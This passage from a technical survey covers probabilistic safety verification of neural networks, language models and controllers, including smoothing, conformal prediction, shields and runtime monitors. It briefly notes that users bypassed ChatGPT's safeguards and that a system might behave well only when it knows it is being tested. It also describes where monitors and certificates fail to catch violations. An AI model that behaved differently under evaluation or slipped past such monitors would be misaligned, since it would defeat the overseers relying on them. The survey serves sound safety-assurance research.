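Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, conclude that verifying large models directly faces severe problems of scale and specification. They would leave the model untrusted and prove properties of the simpler parts around it. For example, a language model might propose a route for a delivery robot, while a small verified program rejects any route that enters a forbidden area. The proof then depends on the map and on the robot's estimate of its position, which may come from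 another neural network.

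## Probability guarantees over a network's inputs

One counterexample refutes a robustness property, even if the network gives the right answer for every other input it will ever receive. A *probabilistic guarantee* tolerates some failures but limits how often they happen. Given a network f, a probability distribution D over its inputs and a set S of safe outputs, the aim is to show that for a random x from D,

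P(f(x) ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the failure rate people are willing to accept, such as one in a million.

Researchers use the word "certified" for three different claims that involve probability. A *proved bound* is a theorem about f and D, so if a sound verifier reports that f is safe with probability at least 0.99, the bound is true. A *statistical estimate* comes from running f on random samples from D, which may be unrepresentative. "95% confidence" means that the method gives a false bound at most 5% of the time. A *worst-case proof for a randomized classifier* covers every input within some distance of a given one, as local robustness does. Its probabilities come from noise that the classifier adds to its input, not from D.

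### Splitting the inputs

Suppose a network computes y = 2x, x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the output is safe if y ≥ 0.9. Interval arithmetic on the whole range puts y between 0.8 and 1.2, which includes both safe and unsafe values. A verifier can cut the range in half and check each piece, then cut the undecided piece again.

| Piece of the input range | Range of y | Verdict | Probability of the piece |
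| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.0 to 1.2 | Safe | 0.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.8 to 1.0 | Undecided, so cut again | 0.5 |
| 0.45 to 0.5 | 0.9 to 1.0 | Safe | 0.25 |
| 0.4 to 0.45 | 0.8 to 0.9 | Unsafe, except at the endpoint 0.45 | 0.25 |

After one cut, the verifier can show that the probability of a safe output is between 0.5 and 1. After the second, it can show that the probability is exactly 0.75, since a single endpoint has probability zero. In general, the lower bound is the total probability of the safe pieces, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe ones. Both bounds hold no matter when the verifier stops.

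An approximation has no such protection. *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) describes a method that groups the inputs and runs the network only on the centre of each group. With two groups in this example, the centres are 0.45 and 0.55 and the outputs are 0.9 and 1.1. Both outputs are safe, so the method would estimate the probability of a safe output as 1.

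Cutting takes a lot of computation when a network has many inputs, because halving the range of each of d inputs produces 2ᵈ boxes. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead samples some inputs, checks which are safe, and cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe ones, which leaves large boxes on either side. It then uses linear bounds to prove that a box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and works next on the undecided box with the highest probability. The samples only determine where to cut, so an unlucky sample can loosen the bounds but cannot make them false. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), for which the probability of a box is easy to compute.

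Li and colleagues tested nine of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks on a property that counts the advisory "clear of conflict" as unsafe. For one network, they proved in 47 seconds that the probability of safety is at least 0.9847. An earlier tool, ProbStar, took 316 seconds and only bounded that probability between 0.934 and 0.997. Plain halving did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. The new method's upper and lower bounds differed by 0.015 to 0.076 across the nine.

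The gaps were much wider, from 0.08 to 0.65, for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs instead of five but only 100 neurons instead of 300, although the method also stopped splitting undecided boxes at a larger size. ProbStar's gaps were wider still. A gap of 0.65 is nearly useless, and even the best ACAS Xu result allows a failure rate of 1.5%, so these methods are far from proving rates like one in a million.

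### Splitting the neurons

Branch and bound can also split on neurons, as it does when it proves local robustness. The earlier two-neuron network computes

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Let x₁ be uniform between 0.3 and 0.7 and x₂ uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, and count the output as safe if y ≥ 0.8. In the half of cases where x₁ ≥ x₂, y equals 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. In the other half, y equals x₁ + x₂, which is below 0.8 in a triangle with one sixteenth of the total probability. Splitting the inputs once, at x₁ = x₂, therefore gives the exact probability of a safe output, 15/16. Boxes could only approximate it, because the triangle has a diagonal edge.

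Wang and Tsiotras (2025) turned this idea into a verifier, BaB-prob, and proved it sound and complete for ReLU networks. In their tests, the verifier had two minutes to decide whether a network kept the right answer with probability at least 95% when small Gaussian noise was added to its input. The table shows how many problems each method settled and its average time, with BaB-prob's results taken from the better of its two versions.

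| Network | Inputs | BaB-prob | Splitting inputs | Linear bounds without splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 100%, 0.25 s | 33%, 80 s | 70%, 0.02 s |
| Digits, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 57%, 65 s | 7%, 112 s | 7%, 0.05 s |
| Small colour images, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 33%, 85 s | 0%, 120 s | 3%, 0.05 s |
| safeNLP | 30 | 99.8%, 1 s | 42%, 74 s | 35%, 0.01 s |
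| ACAS Xu | 5 | 48%, 64 s | 92%, 15 s | 10%, 0.03 s |

Splitting inputs was better only when there were very few of them. (It did well on ACAS Xu here, unlike in Li and colleagues' tests, but it only had to decide whether a probability was above 95%, not to pin the value down.)

The image results don't fully show that the network "keeps the right answer", because each test compared the correct class with only one randomly chosen wrong class. The network might still have confused the image with another class. The published results are also statistical estimates, not proved bounds. Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probability of each branch from 100,000 samples because computing it exactly was too slow. The resulting confidence was above 99.99% in nearly every case.

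### How many trials are enough?

Sampling can also replace the verifier altogether. Run the network on n independent inputs from D, and suppose it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because e⁻³ is roughly 0.05. A tester who sees no failures can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. After a single failure in n trials, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

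The *Clopper–Pearson interval* extends this calculation to any number of failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which reserves half of the 5% error for a lower limit. With no failures, the two-sided upper limit is about 3.7/n.

The number of trials doesn't depend on the size of the network or its number of inputs, so this method works for systems that no verifier can handle. It is weak at establishing very small failure rates, which matter when a system processes many inputs. Even at one failure per million images, a system with a camera that records 30 images a second would fail about every nine hours.

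The calculation also assumes that nobody keeps testing until the result is good. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a network, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no failures in its test, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Every repaired version needs a fresh sample, and the developer has to include the failed attempts in the calculation.

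Researchers can estimate the probability of rarer failures by searching for them and correcting for the search. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) look for prompts that make a model write at extreme length or repeat itself. For example, their method might keep the worst tenth of a sample of prompts, generate similar ones, keep the worst tenth again, and find that half of the next batch passes the threshold for failure. The estimated probability is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5%. The method can take as few as 200 runs.

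*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weights each response according to how likely the original model was to write it. Both methods can reveal failures that ordinary sampling would miss, but their estimates have no guaranteed error bound. If the search misses a kind of failure, the estimate will be too low.

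### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses sampling to prove robustness against an attacker. Start with any classifier. The *smoothed* classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, runs the original classifier on many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if the top class has probability p > ½ under the noise, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a Euclidean distance of

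r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the radius is about 1.16.

The proof works because moving the input by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, and the new cloud overlaps the old one. The top class's share of the cloud therefore can't collapse at once. In the worst case it falls to

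Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

In the example, that is 63% at a distance of 1 and reaches 50% at 1.16, where another class could take over.

The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a radius of 0.5. But the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Each answer also requires running the network many times. Adding more noise gives a larger radius but usually makes the classifier less accurate.

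Users don't know p exactly, so they estimate a lower bound by sampling, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. If the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies of an input, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence. The radius is then about 3.8σ, and certifying a larger radius would take more samples.

Smoothing also does not correct a faulty requirement. A radius of 1.16 around the earlier image of a distant pedestrian would include the version with the pedestrian painted over.

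### Conformal prediction

Unlike robustness, which concerns whether a network's answers are stable, *conformal prediction* concerns whether they are correct. It replaces the network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with probability at least 1 − α. There is no formula for "contains a pedestrian", so the method uses labelled examples instead.

Suppose α = 0.1 and there are 99 labelled images not used in training. Each image gets a score, such as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label, so a high score means the network did badly. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, say 0.7. For a new image, the set includes every label whose score would be at most 0.7, that is, every label the network gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the network gives "pedestrian" 0.6, "cyclist" 0.35 and "pole" 0.05, the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}.

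The guarantee requires the 99 old images and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent samples from one distribution are always exchangeable. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability at least 90%. This holds however bad the network is, but a poor network produces large sets, and a set that lists every label is correct but useless.

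The 90% is an average over all images. If a fifth of the images were taken at night, the sets could be right 99% of the time during the day and only 54% at night. Exchangeability fails when a new camera replaces the old one, when the seasons change, or when someone chooses the new image to fool the network.

### Certificates for language models

For language models, D is a distribution over prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing such distributions. A user supplies a graph of concepts or questions, along with rules for choosing parts of it at random and turning them into prompts. The language ensures that the samples are independent, as the Clopper–Pearson calculation requires. Hand-written scripts can easily violate this requirement.

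*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) defines probability distributions over whole conversations. The questions come from three categories of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and a graph links questions with similar meanings. One distribution picks questions at random, another follows the links, and a third imitates an attacker who usually moves closer to the harmful goal after an answer and backs off after a refusal. A judge model decides whether any response in the conversation was catastrophic.

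Both projects sample responses, so they treat the model as a black box. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead computes proved bounds for one prompt, using the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). The tool grows a tree of possible responses and always extends the most probable unfinished one. The bounds are calculated as they were for boxes. If the finished responses include safe ones with a total probability of 0.6 and unsafe ones with 0.15, the chance of a safe response is between 0.6 and 0.85.

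Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, far larger than anything in the verification competition. They called a prompt "safe" if the chance of an acceptable response was at least 90%, and "risky" otherwise. In the toxicity test, the tool proved 142 of 300 prompts safe and 54 risky for the smallest model, leaving 104 undecided. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it proved one safe and 279 risky. Each prompt took about two minutes. However, responses were limited to 32 tokens, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length.

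Because the 300 prompts were random samples, Wadhwa and colleagues could also bound the share of risky prompts in D. This guarantee combines a proof for each prompt with a statistical estimate across prompts.

| Source | Which prompts D covers | Certified result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* | Conversations made from HarmBench questions | Catastrophic responses in up to at least 70% of conversations, for the worst model |
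| Chaudhary and colleagues | Driving scenes with a right turn in the rain | Qwen-VL gives incorrect and unsafe responses at least 90% of the time |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Requests for leaked email addresses, combined with hostile instructions | At least 42% of prompts are risky for every model tested |

These certificates show that models are unsafe, not that they are safe. The models are no longer current, so the percentages are probably out of date. Frequent failure is also much easier to certify than rare failure. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' tests on a single harmful prompt, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, and the upper limit on their probability was 5%. A search through the tree of responses proved a lower limit of about 4 in 10 million, so the true probability could be anywhere between the two.

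The safe set S needs a definition too. In several of Nazeri and colleagues' tests, a response counts as harmful if it contains any of three listed terms, so a refusal that mentions one of them would count as a failure. Wadhwa and colleagues note that their guarantees are relative to the check the user picks. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which certifies models with imperfect AI judges, warns that any bias in the human labels used for certification carries over to the result.

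### The distribution is part of the specification

A proof about the input distribution D applies to a deployed network only if the inputs the network receives follow D. This is an environment assumption, and an attacker will deliberately violate it.

Suppose a network classifies a colour image of 3,072 numbers correctly, and the nearest wrong answer lies across a flat boundary at a distance of 0.5. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number moves the image by about 5.5, eleven times the distance to the boundary, but almost always in a harmless direction. The probability of crossing the boundary is Φ(−5), or about one in 3.5 million. An attacker who knows the right direction can cross it every time by moving the image slightly more than 0.5. A guarantee that the network is "safe with probability 99.9999%" under this noise would therefore be true but would not protect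 against the attacker.

Accidental changes are less extreme, but they can still invalidate a guarantee. In the y = 2x example, the failure rate is 25% when x is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6. If the inputs drift so that x is always below 0.5, the failure rate rises to 50%, even though the network is the same.

One reply is to prove the property for a set of distributions. If the new distribution never makes any event more than c times as likely as D does, a failure rate of δ under D can become at most cδ. In the example c is 2, and the limit of 50% is exactly right. Another way to define the set is to limit how far the probability of any event may change. If no probability changes by more than ε, the new failure rate is at most

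δ + ε

With δ at one in a million and ε at 1%, the limit is just over 1%, so nearly all the precision of the original proof is lost. Someone must also justify c or ε, and past data may be a poor guide to next year's inputs. If the set includes every distribution over a region, it includes one that always produces the worst input, so the guarantee holds only if no input in the region fails, as in ordinary worst-case verification.

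Worst-case verification is not a practical alternative for language models. Even if the methods could handle such large models, Chaudhary and colleagues argue that some failures are inevitable among so many possible prompts. A claim that no prompt ever causes harm would probably be false of every current model, so it couldn't show which models are safer. Failure rates are useful for this comparison if everybody measures them under the same D, but that doesn't justify treating them as the risk of deploying a model. Eshra and colleagues state that their probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

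The distribution D can also include attacks. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) notes that its guarantee doesn't restrict the content of the distribution, and certifies a judge on a dataset made up entirely of attempts to break models' safety training. The guarantee covers attackers who keep using the same methods, but real attackers look for methods that still work. They also learn from failure in more ways than a simulated attacker that only moves between questions on a fixed graph.

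This weakness matters much less for certificates of danger. If a simple random attacker succeeds in 70% of conversations, a cleverer one can copy it and do at least as well. But if the random attacker succeeds only once in a million conversations, a cleverer one may still succeed every time.

A developer can instead sample D from real use and repeat the certification when conditions change. According to Eshra and colleagues, OpenAI estimates how often its models misbehave by simulating conversations like those in deployment, but the method becomes imprecise for very rare behaviours. Developers would also have to repeat the certification often. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* requires a new calculation after any change to the model that writes the responses, the way it samples them, or the mix of prompts. Each calculation takes one pass over a newly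 labelled sample, which is manageable if a few thousand examples are enough. For a failure rate of one in a million, each change would require another three million labelled examples.

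## Probability guarantees for systems that act over time

The guarantees in the previous section cover a single answer to a single input. A robot or a vehicle makes thousands of decisions in a row, and one failure may be enough to cause an accident. If each decision has an independent failure chance of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 decisions is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

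To keep the chance of any failure in such a run below 1%, each decision may fail only about once in a million times.

Failures are often not independent either, because a system's actions affect what it encounters next. If a car drifts slightly towards the verge, its camera may record images unlike those used in testing, and the network may then steer it further off course. A guarantee for the whole run therefore needs a model of how the system's actions change its surroundings.

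### Calculating the risk of a whole run

The usual model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a starting state, the actions available in each state, and the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. A *policy* chooses the actions, and it can be a trained network. The requirement "the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.01" becomes

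P(◇ unsafe) ≤ 0.01

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross three sections of a warehouse. In each of sections 1 and 2, it can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of collision or a detour with none. Section 3 has only one route, which also has a 10% chance of collision. These probabilities come from a small example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026).

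A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, can calculate the risk by working backwards from the end. The risk from section 3 onwards is 0.1. From section 2 onwards, it is 0.1 with the detour and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 with the shortcut. Repeating the calculation for section 1 gives the risk of the whole run.

| Section 1 | Section 2 | Probability of a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detour | Detour | 0.1 |
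| Detour | Shortcut | 0.19 |
| Shortcut | Detour | 0.19 |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | 0.271 |

No policy can meet a limit of 0.05, and every policy meets a limit of 0.3. With a limit of 0.2, the robot can take either shortcut but not both.

If the robot can return to an earlier state, the risk in that state depends on itself. Say the robot has to pass through a busy door. On each attempt it gets through with probability 0.5, has to try again with probability 0.49, and collides with probability 0.01. The total risk x satisfies

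x = 0.01 + 0.49x

so x is about 0.0196, nearly twice the risk of a single attempt. For larger models the tools solve many such equations together. The largest model that Heck and colleagues used has about 87,000 states, and computing the lowest achievable risk took less than a second.

### Certificates for neural controllers

A model checker that lists states can't handle a drone whose position and speed can be any real numbers. Researchers instead look for a *supermartingale certificate*, a function V that gives every state a number and meets four conditions:

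- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 100 in every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches an unsafe state, the expected value of V after the next step is never higher than its current value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1%. To see why, imagine a gambler who starts with £1, can't go into debt, and plays only games that are fair or worse. She stops if she ever has £100. Her expected wealth never exceeds £1. If she reaches £100 with probability p, her expected wealth is at least £100p, so p can't exceed 1/100, however long she plays.

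For the robot that takes both detours, V can be 1 in each section, 0 at the destination and 10 after a collision. In section 3 the expected next value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, so V doesn't rise on average. The certificate proves that the risk is at most 1/10, which is the exact risk.

For a neural controller, researchers usually train a second network to serve as V. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use a loop with three steps:

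1. A learner trains V to meet the conditions at sampled states, and may adjust the controller too.
2. A verifier divides the space of states into small cells. It calculates the expected next value of V from the centre of each cell, then uses a Lipschitz constant (a limit on how fast a function can change) to cover the rest of the cell.
3. If the check fails, the verifier splits the cell. If V breaks a condition at the centre itself, no splitting can help, so the verifier returns counterexamples and the learner trains again.

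Their version also requires V to fall by at least a fixed amount on average at each step until the system reaches the goal. This excludes controllers that stay safe by never reaching the goal, like the traffic lights that stayed red forever.

Very low risks are hard to certify. For a risk of one in a million, V must rise from 1 in the starting states to 1,000,000 in the unsafe ones, and a function that steep needs tiny cells. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to output the logarithm of V, which must rise only from 0 to about 14. In one of their examples with a risk of one in 10,000, this allows cells more than 60 times wider in each dimension.

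*Training with Hard Constraints*, by Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), covers systems that change continuously in time. They build the check on the cells into the training, so V is valid as soon as the training error reaches zero. For systems with more dimensions, they replace the cells with random samples of states.

| Source | Numbers describing the state | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Badings and colleagues | 2 | Probability of reaching the goal safely at least 99.9999% on all four tasks, in under three minutes on average |
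| Badings and colleagues | 3 | At least 99.9999% on one task and 99.99% on another |
| Badings and colleagues | 4 | At least 99.99%, but only in 5 of 10 attempts |
| Kong and colleagues, cells | Up to 5 | V meets the conditions everywhere |
| Kong and colleagues, samples | At least 10 | With high confidence, V meets the conditions except in a small region |

The exception in the last row matters because even a small region can lie on the controller's usual path. If V violates the conditions there, the bound on the risk no longer follows.

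The number of dimensions also severely limits these certificates. A car's map position, heading and speed already take four numbers, while even a small colour image takes 3,072. The certificates assume that something else, perhaps another network, has already turned the sensor readings into an accurate description of the state.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, might make certificates easier to obtain. Many of its methods already estimate a *value function*, the future reward expected from each state. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) proved that, with a suitable reward and under some technical conditions, a constant minus the value function is a valid certificate for a policy that satisfies a temporal rule with probability 1. They tested this on a small grid world, where they could compute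 the value function by solving equations, and confirmed the probabilities with PRISM. A neural network would learn only an approximate value function, so a verifier would still have to check it.

### Shielding

A certificate helps little while a controller is still learning, because the controller makes mistakes as it learns by trial and error. A *shield*, a verified component placed between the learner and the machine, replaces any action that would break a temporal rule with a permitted one.

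In the classical form, the rule is absolute, such as □ ¬collision. Engineers use a model to find the states from which the system can avoid a collision forever, and the shield permits only actions certain to lead to those states. The guarantee holds whatever the learner does, and the shield never interferes with a policy that already obeys the rule. Zheng and colleagues propose a related design for systems that contain large AI models, in which a monitor watches the learned controller and a simpler, verified controller can take over.

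The warehouse robot can't satisfy an absolute rule, because section 3 always carries some risk. It needs a shield that enforces a probability limit, which is harder to design. One simple shield blocks an action only if it more than doubles the lowest achievable risk. In section 1, the shortcut raises that risk from 0.1 to 0.19, so the shield allows it. The numbers are the same in section 2, so the shield allows that shortcut too, and the total risk is 0.271. Heck and colleagues point out that checking each step separately in this way doesn't guarantee any overall limit.

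A shield can instead keep a budget for risk, as Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do. Suppose the robot starts with a budget of 0.2 and takes the first shortcut. The budget y that remains in section 2 must satisfy

0.1 × 1 + 0.9y ≤ 0.2

so y is at most 0.111. The second shortcut needs 0.19, so the shield blocks it, while the detour needs only 0.1. If the robot starts with the detour, it keeps the full 0.2 and can take the second shortcut.

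Heck and colleagues proved that no shield of the kind they study can guarantee the probability limit and also allow every policy that meets it. In an example like the one they used, a coin toss sends the robot into corridor A or corridor B, each with a safe route and a route that always ends in a collision, and the limit on the probability of collision is 0.5. A policy that takes the dangerous route in only one corridor meets the limit, but one that takes it in both always collides. When the robot is in A, even a shield that remembers the past can't observe what the robot would have done in B, so it has to either block some acceptable policies or allow an unacceptable one. The budget method avoids the problem by making the learner divide the budget between the corridors before the coin toss.

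Heck and colleagues measured how much shields interfere by calculating the share of an agent's chosen actions that the shields allowed. The table shows results for a simulated delivery drone whose policy ignores safety, with a 20% limit on the probability of reaching a bad state.

| Shield | Probability of a bad state | Actions allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
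| Judges each step separately | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from recorded runs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The shield in the last row starts by allowing only the safest actions. It adds permissions from recorded runs one at a time, as long as the worst policy they jointly allow stays within the limit. With a limit of 1%, it allowed 21.8% of the drone's actions, hardly more than the classical shield. These figures don't measure lost performance directly, since a substitute action may work just as well.

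Some shields assess only the immediate action and can miss later dangers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that looking several steps ahead sharply increases the computation, and proposes evaluating whole manoeuvres instead.

### When the probabilities are estimates

The proofs about the robot all rely on the figure of 10%, which somebody has to measure. If the real risk of the first shortcut is 12%, taking it and then the detour leads to a collision with probability

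0.12 + 0.88 × 0.1 = 0.208

This breaks the limit of 0.2 even if the model checker and the shield work perfectly.

One remedy is to replace each probability with an interval. Suppose the robot has collided on 10 of 100 test runs through the shortcut. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the risk is then about 4.9% to 17.6%. If the true figure were 17.6%, the whole run would have a risk of about 26%, so a cautious shield blocks the shortcut. With 1,000 collisions in 10,000 tests, the upper end falls to about 10.6% and the risk of the run to 19.5%, so the shield can allow it. (This treats the risk in section 3 as known.)

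Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this for a whole MDP. They build their shield as if an adversary picked the worst probabilities within the intervals. They prove that the shield keeps the real system within the limit if every real probability lies in its interval, and they choose the intervals so that, with 95% confidence, all of them contain the real probabilities. The guarantee is therefore that, with 95% confidence, the chance of a violation is at most the limit.

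They tested the method on two versions of each of three simulated tasks, including a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built on the best single estimates often broke the limit when there were few or a moderate number of samples. The interval shields stayed within the limit but earned less reward, and with very few samples they sometimes could not be built. As the data grew, they earned nearly as much reward as a shield that used the true probabilities.

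No amount of sampling can show that an event is impossible. A forklift that never appeared in 10,000 tests might still appear in the next one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that they know which transitions can happen, or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. Samples alone cannot establish either assumption, and the second excludes any transition rarer than that minimum.

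A robot that relies on a camera has far too many possible observations to estimate a probability for each. Researchers can train a *world model*, which compresses the observations into a manageable number of abstract states and predicts how actions change them. Its *abstraction error* η can be defined as the most by which it misjudges the probability of any event at the next step. Over T steps, the predicted probability of an event can be wrong by as much as

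T × η

With an error of 0.001 and a run of 1,000 steps, this bound is 1, so a proof about the model guarantees nothing about the real system. Small errors in the model accumulate over a run much as small failure rates do, so keeping the difference below 1% requires an error below 0.00001 at each step.

Doing without a transition model doesn't remove the problem. The shield in *ProSh* (2025) relies on a *critic*, a learned estimate of future cost. The bound on the total cost includes the term

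2γΔ / (1 − γ)

where Δ is the critic's error and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later costs less weight. If γ is 0.99, the bound multiplies the critic's error by 198.

### Learning after the proof

A certificate, like any proof about a network, must be checked again after further training. A shield's guarantee covers any policy, so the learner can keep changing without a new check as long as the model of the surroundings stays accurate.

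Heck and colleagues show that engineers can safely extend the shield between runs, but that extending it during a run can break the limit even if every version of the shield is safe. In the example with two corridors, suppose the shield at first blocks both dangerous routes but permits one as soon as the robot requests it. The shield then permits the dangerous route in A in runs that go to A, and the one in B in runs that go to B. Each extended shield permits only one dangerous route, but the robot collides in every run.

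The surroundings may also change after deployment. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks whether a certificate still holds while the system runs. A single rise in V does not show that the certificate has failed, because V only has to stay level or fall on average. The monitor therefore places imaginary bets that V will rise by more than the certificate allows. It starts with a wealth of 1 and raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 20. While the certificate is valid, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so by the gambler's argument the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/20.

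The monitor can miss real violations or find them late. In a simulated building with a heating loss of 8%, a version that gave more weight to observations from similar states raised an alarm in all 50 runs, but only after a median of 3,043 observations. Two other versions never raised one. When the researchers weakened another controller by 5%, every step violated the certificate, yet no version detected this in more than 19 of 50 runs. When they weakened it by 20%, all versions detected the violation in every run. Some of these misses may be harmless, because a violated certificate means only that the proof no longer applies, and the system may still be safe. But a monitor that needs thousands of observations offers little protection against a sudden change.

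Learning can also take a system into places where its world model is poor, even if the surroundings stay the same. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and then finds a promising shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has no data on the forklifts that use it. Researchers can already measure the abstraction error of some learned models, but an average error measured in the corridor reveals little about the shortcut, and Delgrange says such estimates often rely on a fixed dataset or a fully explored environment.

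Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates separately for different parts of the environment as the robot learns, and marking the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data. A related method, *safe policy improvement*, keeps every world model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the current one in all of them. This works for small problems with plenty of recorded data. Theorems now extend it to deep neural networks, but Delgrange reports that there are still no practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

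For unfamiliar environments, Delgrange suggests having a language model write the world model as a PRISM program. A model checker such as Storm would check the program against the specification, and the language model would revise it after each counterexample or new observation. People can read such a program, unlike a model hidden in a network's parameters. This is a research plan that has not yet been tested. Storm can calculate the probability of a collision in the program, but if the language model has left out something the system could hit, such as a forklift, that probability will be too low.

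## Can a general AI system be proved safe?

Each robot and controller in the previous section had one job, and someone could list the states it had to avoid. A general AI system, such as a language model that can operate a computer, may take on almost any task, and nobody can list everything it might affect. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) nonetheless argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees for such systems once the systems are capable enough to be dangerous.

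"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes a framework with three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks the system, or each of its outputs, against the specification within the model, and issues a certificate that others can check.

Suppose an AI system balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. The world model would describe the power stations, the lines, the weather and the customers. The safety specification might be

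P(◇ blackout) ≤ 0.0001

for each year of operation. The AI system's plan would take effect only after the verifier had established this bound within the model. Where nobody knows the odds of an event, the model can contain a range of possibilities, and the proof has to cover them all.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

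| Part | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Models proved to include everything the laws of physics allow, or a specification that holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | The intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for limited properties | A formula for everything people might want, in every context |
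| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated searches that would eventually cover every input | A proved limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider testing alone inadequate. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. They cite bridge building as a precedent for a better approach. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later reduced the rate to below 0.4%. This precedent supports modelling more than proof, since bridge engineers estimate loads and add safety margins without proving that a bridge can't fall.

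In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof the only way to guarantee safe, controlled AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that matches people at most mental work). This is nearly true by definition if only a proof counts as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that such a proof is possible.

The case for a guarantee rests on five premises:

1. People can write a formula that says which effects are acceptable.
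2. They can build a world model whose errors have a known limit.
3. Somebody, or some AI system, can find a proof relative to that model.
4. The guarantee carries over to the system that people deploy.
5. The system remains useful enough for people to choose it.

### Writing "harm" as a formula

Dalrymple and colleagues give one example of a system that never takes an action that may plausibly harm a person. Specifying this formally requires defining both harm and causation.

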